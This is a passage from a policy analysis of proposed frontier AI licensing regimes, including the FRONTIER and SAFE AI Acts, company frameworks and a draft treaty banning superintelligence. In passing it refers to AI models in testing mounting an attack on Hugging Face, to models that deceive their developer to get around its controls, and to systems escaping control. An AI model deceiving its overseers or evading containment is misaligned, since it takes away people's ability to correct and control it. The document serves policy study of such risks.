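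Much of this criticism also applies to Anthropic's framework and the congressional bills, because the power to refuse approval does not provide a reliable test for when to use it. But some duties need no new science, since developers already know how to keep full records, protect their weights and publish their test results. Khan considers disclosure the part of the blueprint most ready to put into practice, and whistleblower protection among the easiest to write into law.

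### Models used inside the company

Several of these designs would have been poorly suited to dealing with the attack on Hugging Face, because the models responsible were still in testing. OpenAI's blueprint, written before the attack, requires CAISI's evaluation only before public release. For internal use, it relies on periodic outside assessments, and its duty to report incidents covers "deployed models".

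Anthropic's framework would require developers to cover internal use in their risk reports. But its definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and Anthropic might have had to report such an attack under that part, depending on the details.

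The July text of the FRONTIER Act handles this better. It makes loss of control reportable even if no one is hurt, gives the developer 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has happened, and extends the evaluator's work to internal use. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam still wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A reporting duty would not have prevented the attack, and the evaluator might not have looked at the right server in time. The SAFE AI Act would require a check before internal use, but even that could come too late if the model caused harm during the test.

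### Slowing development

In June 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the regulated companies, compared frontier AI with cars, aircraft and medicines in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called for tests like the FAA's and a government power to block or reverse a release. He thought the most powerful systems might soon look more like nuclear material and need stricter rules, but he didn't think governments should adopt those rules yet. In his September essay, after the attack on Hugging Face, he changed his mind about slowing development.

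The American and Chinese governments, whose agreement would matter most, gave Amodei little encouragement. Critics can also fairly suspect self-interest, because slower frontier development would benefit his company, which is already among the leaders. But his motives do not determine whether slowing down would reduce the danger.

Companies that wanted to slow down together would also face a legal problem, because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that developers can cooperate on safety. A government order would solve the problem more directly, because each company would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement with its competitors.

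Congress has begun to consider such orders. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI only to track how far AI systems develop their own successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities or how many resources go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To use this power well, officials would need the measure of self-improvement that Khan found missing. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would miss gains from better training methods.

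### Forbidding superintelligence by treaty

A national slowdown would leave other countries free to continue, so some campaigners want a treaty. The Statement on Superintelligence gives two conditions for lifting a ban but no way to enforce the ban. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty with more detail. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a group of countries that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing AI for safe purposes.

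Inspectors would enforce the limits by keeping track of chips. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years,

to reach the banned amount of training. A cheat would therefore need many more chips, which would be harder to hide.

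The owner of a large registered data centre could claim to be running an old model while training a new one. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a trace of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for the traces. If a secret run used 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The method works only if inspectors know where the chips are and nobody can tamper with the records.

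Better training methods would weaken the limit. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years the hidden cluster could do its five years' work in about three weeks. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. The research ban would be far harder to verify, since researchers can work out an idea on a whiteboard.

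The institute's ban would last until AI could be developed without the dangers it lists, so someone would again have to certify that this point had been reached. In 2024 ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group, proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years. A fixed term needs no certification, but it would end whether or not scientists had learned to control the technology. A treaty could combine the two approaches by having its members review the evidence at fixed dates and keep the ban unless the evidence satisfied an agreed majority. Countries would have to agree on the size of that majority before signing, because a rule requiring unanimity would let any one of them keep the ban in place indefinitely.

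### Objections to any licence

**Lost benefits.** A licensing system that delays or refuses a useful model deprives people of some of its benefits, however well officials run it. With the benefit of 100 and loss of 10,000 used earlier, a review whose delay reduces the benefit by 1 is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.01 percentage points. A review that merely repeated the developer's tests might not achieve even that small reduction. Governments could also recover some of the lost time elsewhere. Amodei's June essay points out that new medicines typically spend seven to eight years in the approval process, and argues that regulators should prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some trials once the simulations work. For a patient waiting for a cure, shortening that process by a year could matter more than a month's delay to the AI model that helped find it.

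One objection to licensing is that governments have few people who understand frontier models, and companies pay such people much more. According to Khan, an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, or roughly $20 million for each frontier developer. She thinks the main difficulty would be hiring people, many of whom would have to come from the companies they would judge. Conflict-of-interest rules can reduce that problem but not remove it. Supporters can point out that governments know things companies do not, such as classified details of weapons, and that checking a safety case takes fewer people than building a model. Some of the missing expertise, such as how to predict loss of control, does not exist at the companies either.

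A national licence can stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but it has little force once they are published. An emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Anyone else with a copy could keep using it. A regulator should therefore ask for stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model as an online service.

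Officials can keep a foreign model out of government computers, as OpenAI proposes, or out of the national market, but they cannot stop a company from training it abroad. A licence could still prevent accidents in the home country, where many of the leading developers are based. Covering developers elsewhere would require an international agreement.

**Competition with China.** Critics of licensing argue that it would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. How much it would slow them depends on what the licence covers. A 30-day review before each release would make customers wait a month, but the developer's research need not slow down if it trains its next model in the meantime. If the review came before every training run instead, and each model built on the last, the developer would lose four months over four models.

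A lead is also worth less if nobody can control the model that provides it. An American system that escaped control would endanger Americans whether or not a Chinese company was close behind. The argument is stronger when a rival is close and less careful, because a delay at home could let the more dangerous system arrive first. Even then, a licence can help protect a lead by requiring better security, since a thief who copied the weights would quickly erase it. China already requires approval before companies offer chatbots to the public, so a licence by itself does not stop a country from competing.

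### Objections to a badly designed licence

**Capture by large firms.** Complicated rules can protect companies that are already big. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million but 0.04% from one earning $50 billion. High thresholds avoid this problem for small firms. Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act lets smaller innovators spend their time on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape". But a start-up that grew into a frontier developer would have to meet all the requirements at once, which Khan compares to a tollbooth. The FRONTIER Act makes that change more gradual by increasing duties with company size.

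Big companies can also shape the tests. Khan warns that whoever writes the measure of self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop that measure with the companies. The government could take technical advice from the companies but write the final version itself and publish its methods. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning well-rated evaluators to developers in important cases and paying the evaluators from a common fund, so that companies could not choose the most lenient ones. These measures would not end lobbying, but large companies already have influence because they write their own rules.

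**State power and favouritism.** The order of 12 June showed how much a government can do to one company without public standards. Written criteria, equal treatment and court review would make favouritism easier to expose but would not rule it out. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss makes the decision, and does not need the agreement of the official responsible for AI security.

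Officials can also show favouritism by choosing not to stop a friend's model. Anthropic's framework and the July FRONTIER Act let developers appeal when officials stop them. People who think a model is too dangerous have no matching right to challenge a decision to let it go ahead, although people living near a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing. Congress could add such a right, perhaps with lawyers cleared to see secret evidence.

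A more basic fear is that a government with power over AI companies would take the technology for itself. The 2025 bill directed officials to consider nationalisation as one option for dealing with superintelligence. Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block models, also warns that AI could help a state watch its citizens or use robotic forces that never refuse an unlawful order. A law can allow officials to stop a model without letting them seize it or dictate its political answers. It should also cover the government's own models, whereas FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

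**Free speech.** The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require people to get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films because it did not guarantee a prompt court decision. The Court held that the censor, not the cinema, must go to court and carry the burden of proof. In 1999 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to export licences for encryption software, holding that its source code was speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

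AI developers could argue that their models deserve the same protection. Their case is weaker for weights, because people cannot read them as they read source code, and courts have allowed the government to regulate what software does. A licence based on whether a model could break into computers would therefore be much safer legally than one based on the opinions in its output, as China's is. Tests of a model's output about biological weapons are harder to classify, because instructions are also information. The FRONTIER Act reduces that difficulty by excluding information that is already public in a similar form.

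If judges treated releasing a model as speech, Anthropic's option of making the agency sue would come closest to the procedure *Freedman* requires. FRONTIER's provisional orders, which can last 45 days before an ordinary court challenge, would be at greater risk. The treaty's ban on research would be the hardest part to defend in an American court, because it could stop scientists from publishing ideas, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution.
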